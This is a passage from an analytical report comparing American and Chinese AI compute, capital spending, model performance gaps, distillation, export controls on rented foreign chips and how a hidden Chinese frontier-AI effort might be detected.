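If chips cost the same in both countries, a dollar buys 18% more in China, not the 100% more that the factor of two implies. This would raise Rhodium Group's 15–20% only to about 18–24%. The advantage disappears if chips cost over about 21% more in China. The 18% is probably too high, because the factor of two partly reflects low Chinese prices for services such as haircuts, whereas transformers and cooling equipment are traded internationally.

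Computing power still appears to cost more with Chinese-made chips than with Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, cost $6.4 billion and has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. Carpinelli and colleagues price the American rack at $62,500 per chip, including the building. If its chips match Nvidia's B200, which is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s in Epoch AI's smuggling figures, the rack costs $25,000 per H100-equivalent, less than a third of the Horinger price. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI works partly from satellite images and Huawei may pay less than a customer would for chips it designs itself.

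Huawei's older chips also offset some of the saving on electricity. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's data centres need about 1.1 kilowatts, based on the 1.9 gigawatts and 1.7 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

### How much compute each country has

The most recent national shares come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and adds the chips China makes itself. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. China therefore has about 14% as much of this new compute as the United States, slightly below its 15–20% share of spending.

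The two ratios cover different periods because the spending figure is for 2026 alone. This matters less than it otherwise would because recent purchases make up most of the total. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Conflicting trade records are a larger problem. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

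Other researchers estimate China's total directly, in H100-equivalents. For each type of chip, they divide its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, a method explained in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

| Estimate | Date | China's compute, in H100-equivalents | How the researchers got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, supply | April 2026 | 2.7 million | Shipments, smuggling, domestic production and foreign cloud access |
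| ChinaTalk, demand | April 2026 | 2.8 million | Workloads, divided by an assumed rate of use |
| Institute for Progress | Autumn 2026 | 4.6 million | Domestic chips, legal imports, smuggling and foreign cloud access |

The close agreement between the first two estimates is weak evidence that they are right. The ChinaTalk demand estimate starts with the computing that Chinese chatbots, business software, video generators and other services need, then adds a training cluster, for a minimum of about 558,000 H100-equivalents. It then assumes that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment and divides by that share to get 2.8 million. The article's plausible range for the share is 10–30%, which would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million.

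The third estimate, by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, appears in ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. IFP expects the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with American-designed chips providing about 65%.

IFP also gives the United States a 16-fold advantage, which looks inconsistent with Epoch AI's figures. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* applies it to AI computing power in general, but ServerNews describes it as an advantage in training compute. The narrower reading is more plausible because sixteen times 4.6 million is 74 million H100-equivalents, more than three times the world's total at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's estimates. A larger gap in training also makes sense if American developers concentrate their chips in a few very large clusters.

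All these figures use peak speed, which leaves out memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI has built an index that includes them. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Huawei's chips with slower memory would probably look worse on the index than they do in H100-equivalents.

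### Rented, smuggled and idle chips

China's domestic capex figures exclude spending on the data centres that Chinese companies rent abroad, because the foreign landlords record it. These rentals became common as the United States tightened its export controls. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

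ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented foreign chips provided about a fifth of the compute available to Chinese companies in November 2026. Their share of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models was higher, at a third (about 1.2 million H100-equivalents), because they sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. Most of the foreign sites that Epoch AI has linked to Chinese tenants are in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

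If a fifth of China's total compute is rented abroad, renting adds a quarter to what it has at home. Epoch AI's figure for China then rises from 10% to 12.5%, and China's compute rises from 14% to 17% of the American level, which is within the range for spending. But American companies also have data centres abroad, so adjusting only the Chinese figure overstates China's compute relative to America's. Five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including what they had abroad.

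The American government now restricts these rentals. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. Data centres that share work are counted together towards this threshold, and compute rented through an intermediary also counts, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License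 Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

How much this reduces China's compute depends on enforcement. BIS will judge applications case by case, without published criteria. Chips used only for commercial recommendation systems need no licence, which could be a large gap. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company, probably ByteDance, that has a short-video platform. ChinaTalk also interprets the current rule as not covering data centres in the United States.

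ChinaTalk's model suggests that for every ten percentage points of rented compute the rule stops, China's frontier compute would be delayed by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. A six-month delay, the figure in the article's title, would require the rule to stop about half of the rented compute. Moonshot would be affected sooner, because it trains on rented computers and prefers foreign providers. If it loses all foreign access, it expects the time between major models to grow from six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

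Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two estimates. One starts from alleged cases in indictments and news reports, which add up to nearly 300,000, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of Chinese resellers by how much each probably sells. The range is wide largely because Epoch AI is unsure what share of smuggling is detected, and puts it anywhere between 10% and 80%.

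Chinese capex may include some of these smuggled chips, but not all. One broker arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, whose spending would not appear in a total for technology companies. In the largest case, servers with the computing power of 141,000 H100s cost $2.5 billion, or about $18,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, 660,000 H100-equivalents would cost $12 billion from the manufacturer, and $18–23 billion with the smugglers' mark-up. Spread over 2024 and 2025, that is a noticeable sum compared with Chinese AI capex of about $68 billion in 2025.

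Idle capacity has the opposite effect, but there is no reliable national figure for it. ChinaTalk's 20% is an assumption that counts chips in transit or waiting for their next training run as unused. Racks in the Horinger area are reportedly about 76% full, but that doesn't measure how much the installed chips are used. Without a similar figure for the United States, nobody can say how much idle capacity widens the gap.

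Companies short of chips have to make customers wait. Some clips from ByteDance's video generator take ten hours to process, and Alibaba and Zhipu ration certain services, which sell out within minutes. RAND considers the inefficient allocation of chips to companies one of the wasteful parts of China's industrial policy.

### How far apart are the models?

Stanford HAI put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in March 2026. The figure is based on ratings from Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) lists ratings of 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower rating.

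That percentage has no clear meaning, because only the difference between two ratings matters. As in chess, the difference predicts how often the higher-rated side wins:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

With a 39-point difference, users should prefer the American model in about 56 of every 100 comparisons, leaving ties aside. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave that prediction unchanged but shrink the percentage gap between the ratings to 1.6%, while subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4%. The percentage gap depends on the rating scale's arbitrary starting point. Celsius also has an arbitrary zero, which is why 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

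The 56% is meaningful, but it measures the preferences of Arena's users. If most of them ask questions that both models answer well, a large difference on hard problems will barely affect the figure.

Test scores have a similar weakness. In August 2026, Moonshot's K3 was 95% as capable as Anthropic's Fable 5 on widely used tests, according to Hindustan Times. A few months later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, 72% of the best American model's 65. Newer American models explain some of the change, but the tests also differ, and Artificial Analysis had recently revised its index.

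Many researchers therefore measure the gap by how long ago an American model first matched the best Chinese model's results.

| Estimate | Gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | 3–6 months | Open-weight models with the frontier, September 2026 |
| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | 6–7 months | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4–7 months | Open-weight models with earlier closed models, on cyber tasks |
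| IFP, in Heffernan | About 6.5 months | Chinese and American models on an index of many tests |

NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of the gap between Chinese and American AI has fallen from six to ten months, the range for most of 2025. The new American restrictions could now widen the overall gap to nine months, according to Tom's Hardware.

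A gap measured in months is easier to interpret than one measured in percentages, but it depends on release dates. If an American company finishes a model and keeps it private for three months, the measured gap is about three months too small. A six-month gap also means more when models are improving quickly. A model that is strong in one field can be weaker in another. K3 took first place for coding on Arena within hours of its launch, but a joint American and British assessment found it significantly weaker than the latest American models at cyber tasks.

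### Does China get more for less?

People who call China efficient point out that it spends a fifth as much as the United States and trails by only about six months. But capability does not rise in proportion to spending, because each further step takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one. Even a large advantage in compute therefore produces a modest lead in time. IFP calculates that a 16-fold advantage in training compute would by itself give the United States a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months per doubling.

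China trails by 6.5 months instead of 13. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Distillation saves money because American developers have already paid for the trial and error. They now spend more than half of their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and learns from its successes, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Most attempts can fail before one works. A Chinese developer that collects the successful answers can train its own model on them directly. In one experiment, a small DeepSeek model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. The method works the same way with examples from another company's model.

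Chinese developers appear to distill American models on a large scale. Anthropic says that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Anthropic has an interest in making this accusation, since it wants Congress to act against large-scale distillation. But a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents also found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into industry (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, Khaleej Times, 2026). Reuters adds that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing.

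Followers save in other ways too. Chinese developers can read American research, adopt methods that American developers have already shown to work, and train on the same specialised exercises at lower cost. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls the whole effect "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind a leader to avoid the wind, and estimates that without it China would be 13–14 months behind.

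ChinaTalk's estimate seems to support IFP's figure, but the two may not be independent, because ChinaTalk draws on IFP's work. IFP credits distillation, while ChinaTalk credits every kind of following. Both estimates concern a Chinese AI industry cut off from American research, which nobody has observed.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. A follower that already knows which ideas work can skip much of this spending.

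Much AI spending pays for serving users and probably has little to do with who has the best model. At OpenAI, research and serving users each took about half of the compute in 2025. Across the industry, Epoch AI concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. OpenAI, one of the largest developers, had only about 8% of the total at the end of 2025. A Chinese developer can therefore come close to the frontier without its country matching American capex, provided that it gets enough chips for its own research.

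Some of the efficiency comes from Chinese labs' own work. Chan testified to a US House committee that DeepSeek and Moonshot redesigned attention, the part of a model that relates each word to the others, so that long texts need much less compute and memory. Zhipu then adopted DeepSeek's design. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture.

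ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his researchers from distilling other companies' models. One reported reason was to avoid trouble with Washington. Another, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, was that copying Claude can help ByteDance keep closing the gap but will hardly let it pull ahead.

American developers' new defences against distillation are a partial test of how much following has helped Chinese developers. Anthropic says its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, at a possible cost of 5–7% of its revenue. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Zhipu missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model partly because of such defences. If the gap between American and Chinese models grows towards a year, following probably helped about as much as IFP and ChinaTalk think, but if it stays near six months,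 more of the progress came from Chinese developers' own work. The rule on rented chips took effect at almost the same time, so its effect will be hard to separate from that of the defences.

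## What do the spending figures say about competition in advanced AI?

Spending figures can help show who is ahead in AI only after we decide what "ahead" means. A country can build the best models but use them less than its rival does, or use them widely but depend on foreign chips to run them. *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (Imbrie, Kania and Laskai, 2020) found no single formula for deciding who is winning. At least five separate questions matter, and a different kind of spending is relevant to each.

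| Question | Spending that bears on it | Better physical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Who can build the best models? | Researchers' pay and research compute at leading developers | Compute used in the largest training runs |
| Who can serve them at scale? | Data-centre capex, rented compute, electricity | Installed compute, adjusted for memory and idle chips |
| Who is spreading AI through the economy? | Customers' spending on software, devices and training staff | Share of firms and workers that use AI regularly |
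| Who could withstand a cut in foreign supply? | Chip factories, chipmaking equipment, HBM | AI chips finished each year without foreign parts |
| Who can field military and physical systems? | Defence purchases, robot and vehicle factories | Systems in service, and how much they do without human control |

The gap between the two countries can be very different in physical measures than in spending. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, compares the largest known training runs of 2025. xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, roughly 33 times as many as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which took about 1.5 × 10²⁵. American capital spending on AI that year was only about six times China's. China leads in factory robots, with 2,027,200 in operation in 2024 compared with 393,700 in the United States, according to *Hedged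 Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

People who accept all these figures still disagree about whether to count spending on related industries. Some think only models and compute matter. Others think building chip factories is a way of paying for compute in advance, and others think the competition that matters is over using AI.

### Will general AI decide everything else?

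The case for counting only models and compute has three premises. The first is that AI will become able to do most intellectual work, including designing chips, machines and weapons. The second is that the country that builds such AI first will be able to use it to gain leads in other fields before its rival catches up. The third is that compute largely determines which country builds it first.

Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told a House committee that AI is "the pivotal technology" because it will determine who has the means to lead in virtually all the others (Pottinger, 2026). If he is right, China's robot factories matter little, because whoever has the best AI will soon design better ones.

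Anthropic's Mythos model, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, is some evidence that general ability spreads into other fields. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic did not deliberately train Mythos for cyber tasks, and the skill appeared as the model's general ability improved. Rhodium thinks the same could happen in biology, chemistry and materials science. Until Chinese developers have a comparable model, Chinese companies can't repair the flaws that only Mythos finds. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese security company 360, calls this "one-way transparency".

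But Rhodium expects China to have a comparable model within months, and many of the advantages of a better model take longer than that to put to use. An AI model might design a better robot motor, but the manufacturer would still need magnets made from refined metal. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials. Opening a new rare-earth mine elsewhere takes about eight years on average, though better AI could shorten some of these delays. Morgan Stanley estimates that replacing all the Chinese parts in Tesla's Optimus robot would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000.

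The premise about compute is also weaker than it looks, because followers can copy the leaders. American developers have much more compute, but this has given them a lead of only about six months.

Supporters can reply that this will change once AI does much of the research needed to improve AI. A developer with more compute could then run more automated researchers, and its lead might grow too fast for rivals to keep up by copying. Rhodium lists this possibility among the developments that could strengthen America's compute advantage. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how fast a lead can grow. A lead that stays at six months matters a lot in cyber operations and much less in manufacturing, but if it grows to several years, spending on models and compute may deserve nearly all the weight that Pottinger gives it.

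### Are chip factories compute paid for in advance?

A factory that China builds today may supply its data centres in three years, so leaving it out of the figures could make China look weaker than it will soon be. This holds only if the factory can make AI chips, its owner uses it to make them, and the other necessary parts are available.

Rhodium projects that in 2027 China could make enough logic dies for about 1.2 million Huawei Ascend chips if yields are poor and AI gets a quarter of the country's 7-nanometre capacity. With the same spending on factories, it could make enough for more than 6 million if half the dies work and AI gets half the capacity. Even the higher number only matches the 6 million Blackwell chips that Nvidia shipped in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and Nvidia's chips are more powerful.

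Logic dies are also only one ingredient, and the scarcest ingredient sets the limit:

AI chips with HBM = the smaller of (chips' worth of logic dies) and (chips' worth of HBM)

If China made enough logic dies for 6 million chips but enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for only 1 million, it could finish only 1 million chips with HBM. Spending more on logic factories would not increase that number.

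Extra power stations add nothing to China's AI capacity without chips to use the electricity. Rhodium estimates that by 2030 China will have enough spare power for 280 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware, more than twice the projected American capacity. Huawei's system needs 2.5 times as much energy for the same computing, so with Huawei hardware the same power would support the equivalent of about 110 gigawatts. That would still match the total American compute that Rhodium expects in 2030, but only if China had enough chips.

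Factories can also lose capacity after they open. Chinese chipmakers depend on foreign companies to maintain much of their equipment. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron from servicing restricted machines in Chinese plants. Rhodium warns that the machines could then degrade and eventually fail.

The argument is sound for spending on whatever is scarcest, which is probably now HBM or advanced logic. It is much weaker for Chinese chip spending as a whole, since only about 4–18% of the equipment bought in 2025 was for AI chips. Even the spending on that equipment is better used to forecast compute than added to AI capex. Adding it would count it twice, because AI capex will include the price of the finished chips.

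### Is deployment the real contest?

Brookings argues that Chinese companies are mostly competing to make AI models efficient, get people to adopt them and build them into machines, rather than to reach general AI first. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House technology adviser, says the Chinese "are wiring the factory floor" while Americans look at benchmarks.

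Luong adds that cheap open models let factories use AI, the factories produce data that nobody else has, and the data improve the next models. Beijing encourages this by letting companies record data as an asset on their balance sheets. American chip controls restrict the training of large models but do little to stop factories from collecting data.

Rhodium's layer-by-layer report also covers more than AI models. It scores each of its eight layers from 0 to 4, mainly by market share, and compares China with a "G7+" group of the United States and its allies.

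| Rhodium's assessment | Layers |
|---|---|
| China ahead | Critical raw materials, energy, connected devices |
| About level | AI models |
| G7+ ahead | Semiconductors, cloud infrastructure, digital applications |
| G7+ slightly ahead | Connectivity infrastructure |

These scores don't show which country is ahead overall, because they don't measure how much each layer matters. They also combine American strengths with those of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Europe, so they are a poor guide to what the United States could do alone. Rhodium rates models as a tie even though every model that has advanced the frontier on Epoch AI's index since 2023 was American. Rhodium also considers adoption, and Chinese models made up 41% of 2025 downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for open models, compared with 31% for American models.

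The weakest premise is that China really does lead in deployment. CSIS compares three surveys and finds that they contradict one another:

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI | 56% | 57% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents using AI regularly for work | 25% | 15% |
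| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

McKinsey's figures are for Greater China and North America. Microsoft's percentages imply about 150 million users in China and 58 million in the United States, although the share of people who are users is higher in the United States. That share matters more for raising productivity, while the total number of users matters more for collecting data.

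Older evidence also favours the United States. Jeff Ding, who writes ChinAI, told a Senate committee that China lagged far behind in adopting cloud computing and industrial software, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's adoption of AI isn't as great as Washington fears*. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) predicts that Beijing's plan for 2030 will not work. China leads in factory robots, but most of its robots use hardly any AI.

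Models slightly behind the frontier are also probably not good enough for everything. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, thinks they may be good enough for consumer products, but that in business software, more intelligent models raise productivity and eventually profits. Deployment also requires compute. AI agents working on long tasks usually run in large data centres, so Beijing's adoption targets depend on the same scarce chips as its frontier models. There is little evidence so far that data from robots improve general models.

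Spending figures are least useful for this question, because adoption can rise while spending falls. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, nearly halved its internal AI spending, partly by making cheap Chinese models the default, while its engineers' use of AI grew rapidly. A Chinese factory that downloads a free model may not appear in the spending data.

How much each economy gains from AI probably depends more on deployment than on having the best model, at least while the gap between models stays small. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the security research company Recorded Future, reaches a similar view but finds it unclear which country is ahead. This is a reason to measure adoption directly, but not to count robot factories as investment in frontier AI.

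### Overcounting and the race

Counting investment in robots, vehicles and chips as AI investment makes China's spending on frontier models look larger than it is. American officials who believe the larger figure may spend more, or regulate less, to keep up.

The best-documented overcount began when VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, forecast $70 billion of Chinese AI spending by 2020. She was talking about all spending on AI systems, and did not specify government money or research. A year later, an article in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, compared her figure with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research. Acharya and Arnold found that commentators frequently made this mistake of comparing a whole country's spending with one department's research budget.

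Acharya and Arnold also show how far a guidance-fund headline can be from money spent on AI. They selected 48 Chinese funds that might plausibly invest in AI and worked downwards:

| Step in the 2018 estimate | Amount |
|---|---|
| The funds' announced targets | $628bn |
| Money raised, at about a third of the targets | $209bn |
| Money invested in the year, at a fast rate of 20% | About $40bn |
| Money invested in AI companies | $2–8bn |

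The headline is about 80 to 300 times the final estimate, which Acharya and Arnold think is still probably too high.

Chan (2026) cited a similar figure in testimony to a House committee, saying that embodied AI was a key target of China's "new $138 billion national venture capital guidance fund". Beijing hopes the fund will eventually attract that sum, a trillion yuan, for AI and several other industries. A listener who remembered only the $138 billion could easily have taken it for money already going into AI. Chan did not use the figure to call for a race. He told the committee that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and the race to general AI.

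It is harder to show that a wrong number has changed a policy. In 2024 the US-China Commission urged Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely looked in the commission's report for evidence that China was trying to do the same, and found remarkably little about China's intentions. In a House hearing on DeepSeek, a member of Congress argued for light regulation because China was "racing ahead with fewer constraints", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, an argument that does not depend on spending figures. Edelman thinks American politicians often use the race to justify policies after the fact. If he is right, better spending figures would change fewer decisions than one might hope.

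The AI race can also attract money to adjacent industries in the United States. At a congressional hearing about Chinese copying of AI models, Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a Washington think tank, called for more investment in ordinary chips. He said an iPhone contains three advanced chips and 150 ordinary ones, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*. Factories for ordinary chips may be worth building for other reasons, but they would do little to help American developers train better models.

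### Undercounting and complacency

Stanford HAI's ratio of 23 to 1 between American and Chinese investment in 2025 understates China's spending because it counts only private investment. Among other things, it leaves out most state money. Recorded Future estimates that Chinese guidance funds invest about $16 billion a year in companies that are probably related to AI, more than the $12.4 billion Stanford HAI counts for all private investment in China. Adding the two would lower the ratio to about 10 to 1, but this overstates Chinese investment because the two figures overlap and the $16 billion relies on a broad definition of AI companies.

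The spending figures also exclude public research. Chinese government spending on all research and development grew by about 90% between 2013 and 2023, to $133 billion after adjusting for purchasing power, while American spending grew by 12% to $155 billion (Caixin Global's *China Poised to Overtake US as Top Public Science Funder* (2026)). Only a small part of this spending is for AI, but it trains researchers and funds work that AI companies use.

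American leaders sometimes sound complacent. President Trump has said the United States is leading China "by a lot", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said China is "trailing substantially". Neither gave an investment figure in the remarks that Brookings broadcast, so there is no evidence linking their confidence to the 23-to-1 ratio.

There are clearer examples of official undercounts, though they concern capex and chips instead of private investment. Luong's paper for the US-China Commission, published in March 2026, cites an estimate of less than $40 billion for the 2025 capex of China's major cloud providers, and a forecast that it would stay flat in 2026. The estimate covers five companies and leaves out ByteDance and the telecoms operators. Rhodium's later study of AI financing implies about $68 billion for 2025 and expects spending to double in 2026. (Luong does mention a much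 higher estimate, $98 billion, in a footnote.)

The other example comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls. He told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to the Indian magazine Swarajya. Epoch AI now puts the number at 800,000. The figures may differ partly because they count different things, since Huawei could also assemble chips from dies it had stockpiled. But an official who relied on the lower figure would have thought the export controls were working much better than they were.

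Neither undercount clearly led to a complacent policy. Luong even warns that controls on training compute may not stop China from gaining an advantage through industry. Complacency is a plausible danger, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that inflated figures circulate.

### What would an all-out Chinese effort look like?

Five American companies alone were expected to spend more than $450 billion on AI in 2026. The Apollo Moon programme, the usual comparison, cost about $326 billion in total in today's money, according to CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. To match total American capital spending of about $800 billion, China would have to spend roughly 5.4 trillion yuan a year, or 3.8% of its GDP, compared with 0.7% now.

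China could not buy enough advanced chips with that much money, so an all-out effort would probably begin with the chips it already has. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a day, so by a rough estimate 100,000 of them could repeat Grok 4's training run in about five months. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If a Chinese programme likewise needed ten times the compute of Grok 4's run, it would occupy about 400,000 H100-equivalents for a year, or 9–15% of the 2.7 to 4.6 million that researchers think China has.

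This estimate is optimistic because China's chips are spread across many companies and sites, and many are hard to connect into one large cluster. The frontier has also advanced since Grok 4. But the estimate suggests that Beijing could greatly increase its effort on frontier models by reassigning chips from other uses, with almost no change in national spending.

The table gives the signs that would probably appear, starting with the earliest.

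| Sign | Likely delay | Would spending data show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing lifts its limits on buying foreign AI chips | Weeks | Not until delivery |
| Companies pool chips for one or two developers and ration free chatbots | Weeks to months | No |
| Leading developers stop publishing their best models | Months | No |
| SMIC gives AI chips priority over phone processors | Months | Hardly |
| State funds buy large stakes in model developers | Months | Only if the data include state money |
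| Capex rises sharply at technology and telecoms companies | One or two quarters | Yes, for listed companies |
| New HBM and advanced logic factories open | Years | Yes, in equipment sales |

Each sign could have another explanation. Beijing relaxed its chip limits in 2026 and capital spending doubled, but companies had strong commercial reasons to build. Some Chinese developers have adopted stricter licences because they need revenue. Several signs together would be much stronger evidence, especially if companies gave up profitable uses of their chips.

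The size of new models would help confirm a change. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the largest American models used 800 billion parameters at a time, while Chinese ones used tens of billions. A Chinese model that came close to the American figure would show that its developer had obtained or pooled far more compute, but the effort would have been under way for months by then.

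Rhodium thinks Beijing had settled for cheap models that were good enough, until Mythos showed that a rival's lead in frontier AI could threaten China's security. That gives Beijing some reason to change course, but state investors still favour chips over model developers.

### What could secrecy hide?

China does not publish its military research budget, so Acharya and Arnold inferred an upper limit from spending the government did not itemise. The finance ministry reported 832.7 billion yuan of science and technology spending in 2018 but itemised only 523.9 billion. They assumed that the other 308.8 billion yuan ($44.8 billion) was all military, that 60% of it paid for research, and that 1–10% of the research concerned AI, which gave at most $2.7 billion for military AI research. The last assumption matters most. They based it on civilian agencies because they had no military data, and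 their method would miss a secret AI programme.

Comparisons of military purchases also depend on what counts as AI. CSET puts China's spending at $1.6–2.7 billion a year. Earlier studies put Pentagon spending at $0.8–1.3 billion on AI, with another $1.7–3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems, according to the South China Morning Post. China appears to lead if the American figure covers AI alone, but the United States probably leads if it includes autonomous systems. The Chinese contracts were for tasks such as finding undersea vehicles and tracking American ships, so they provide little evidence about frontier models.

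China could hide the spending on a secret frontier programme more easily than the data centres. To get 400,000 H100-equivalents, it would need about five data centres like Huawei's at Horinger. They would cost about $32 billion, less than the unexplained part of the 2018 science budget, although most of that money must already have had other uses. But they would also need about 840 megawatts of power, and Epoch AI studied Horinger partly from satellite images.

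Recorded Future compares today's uncertainty with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American leaders believed that the Soviet Union had far more missiles than it did. Satellite photographs, rather than better estimates of Soviet spending, settled the matter in 1961. Photographing data centres is easier than auditing them, but photographs can't show what the chips inside are doing. If Beijing took over existing commercial data centres instead of building new ones, customers who lost access would probably be the first outsiders to notice.
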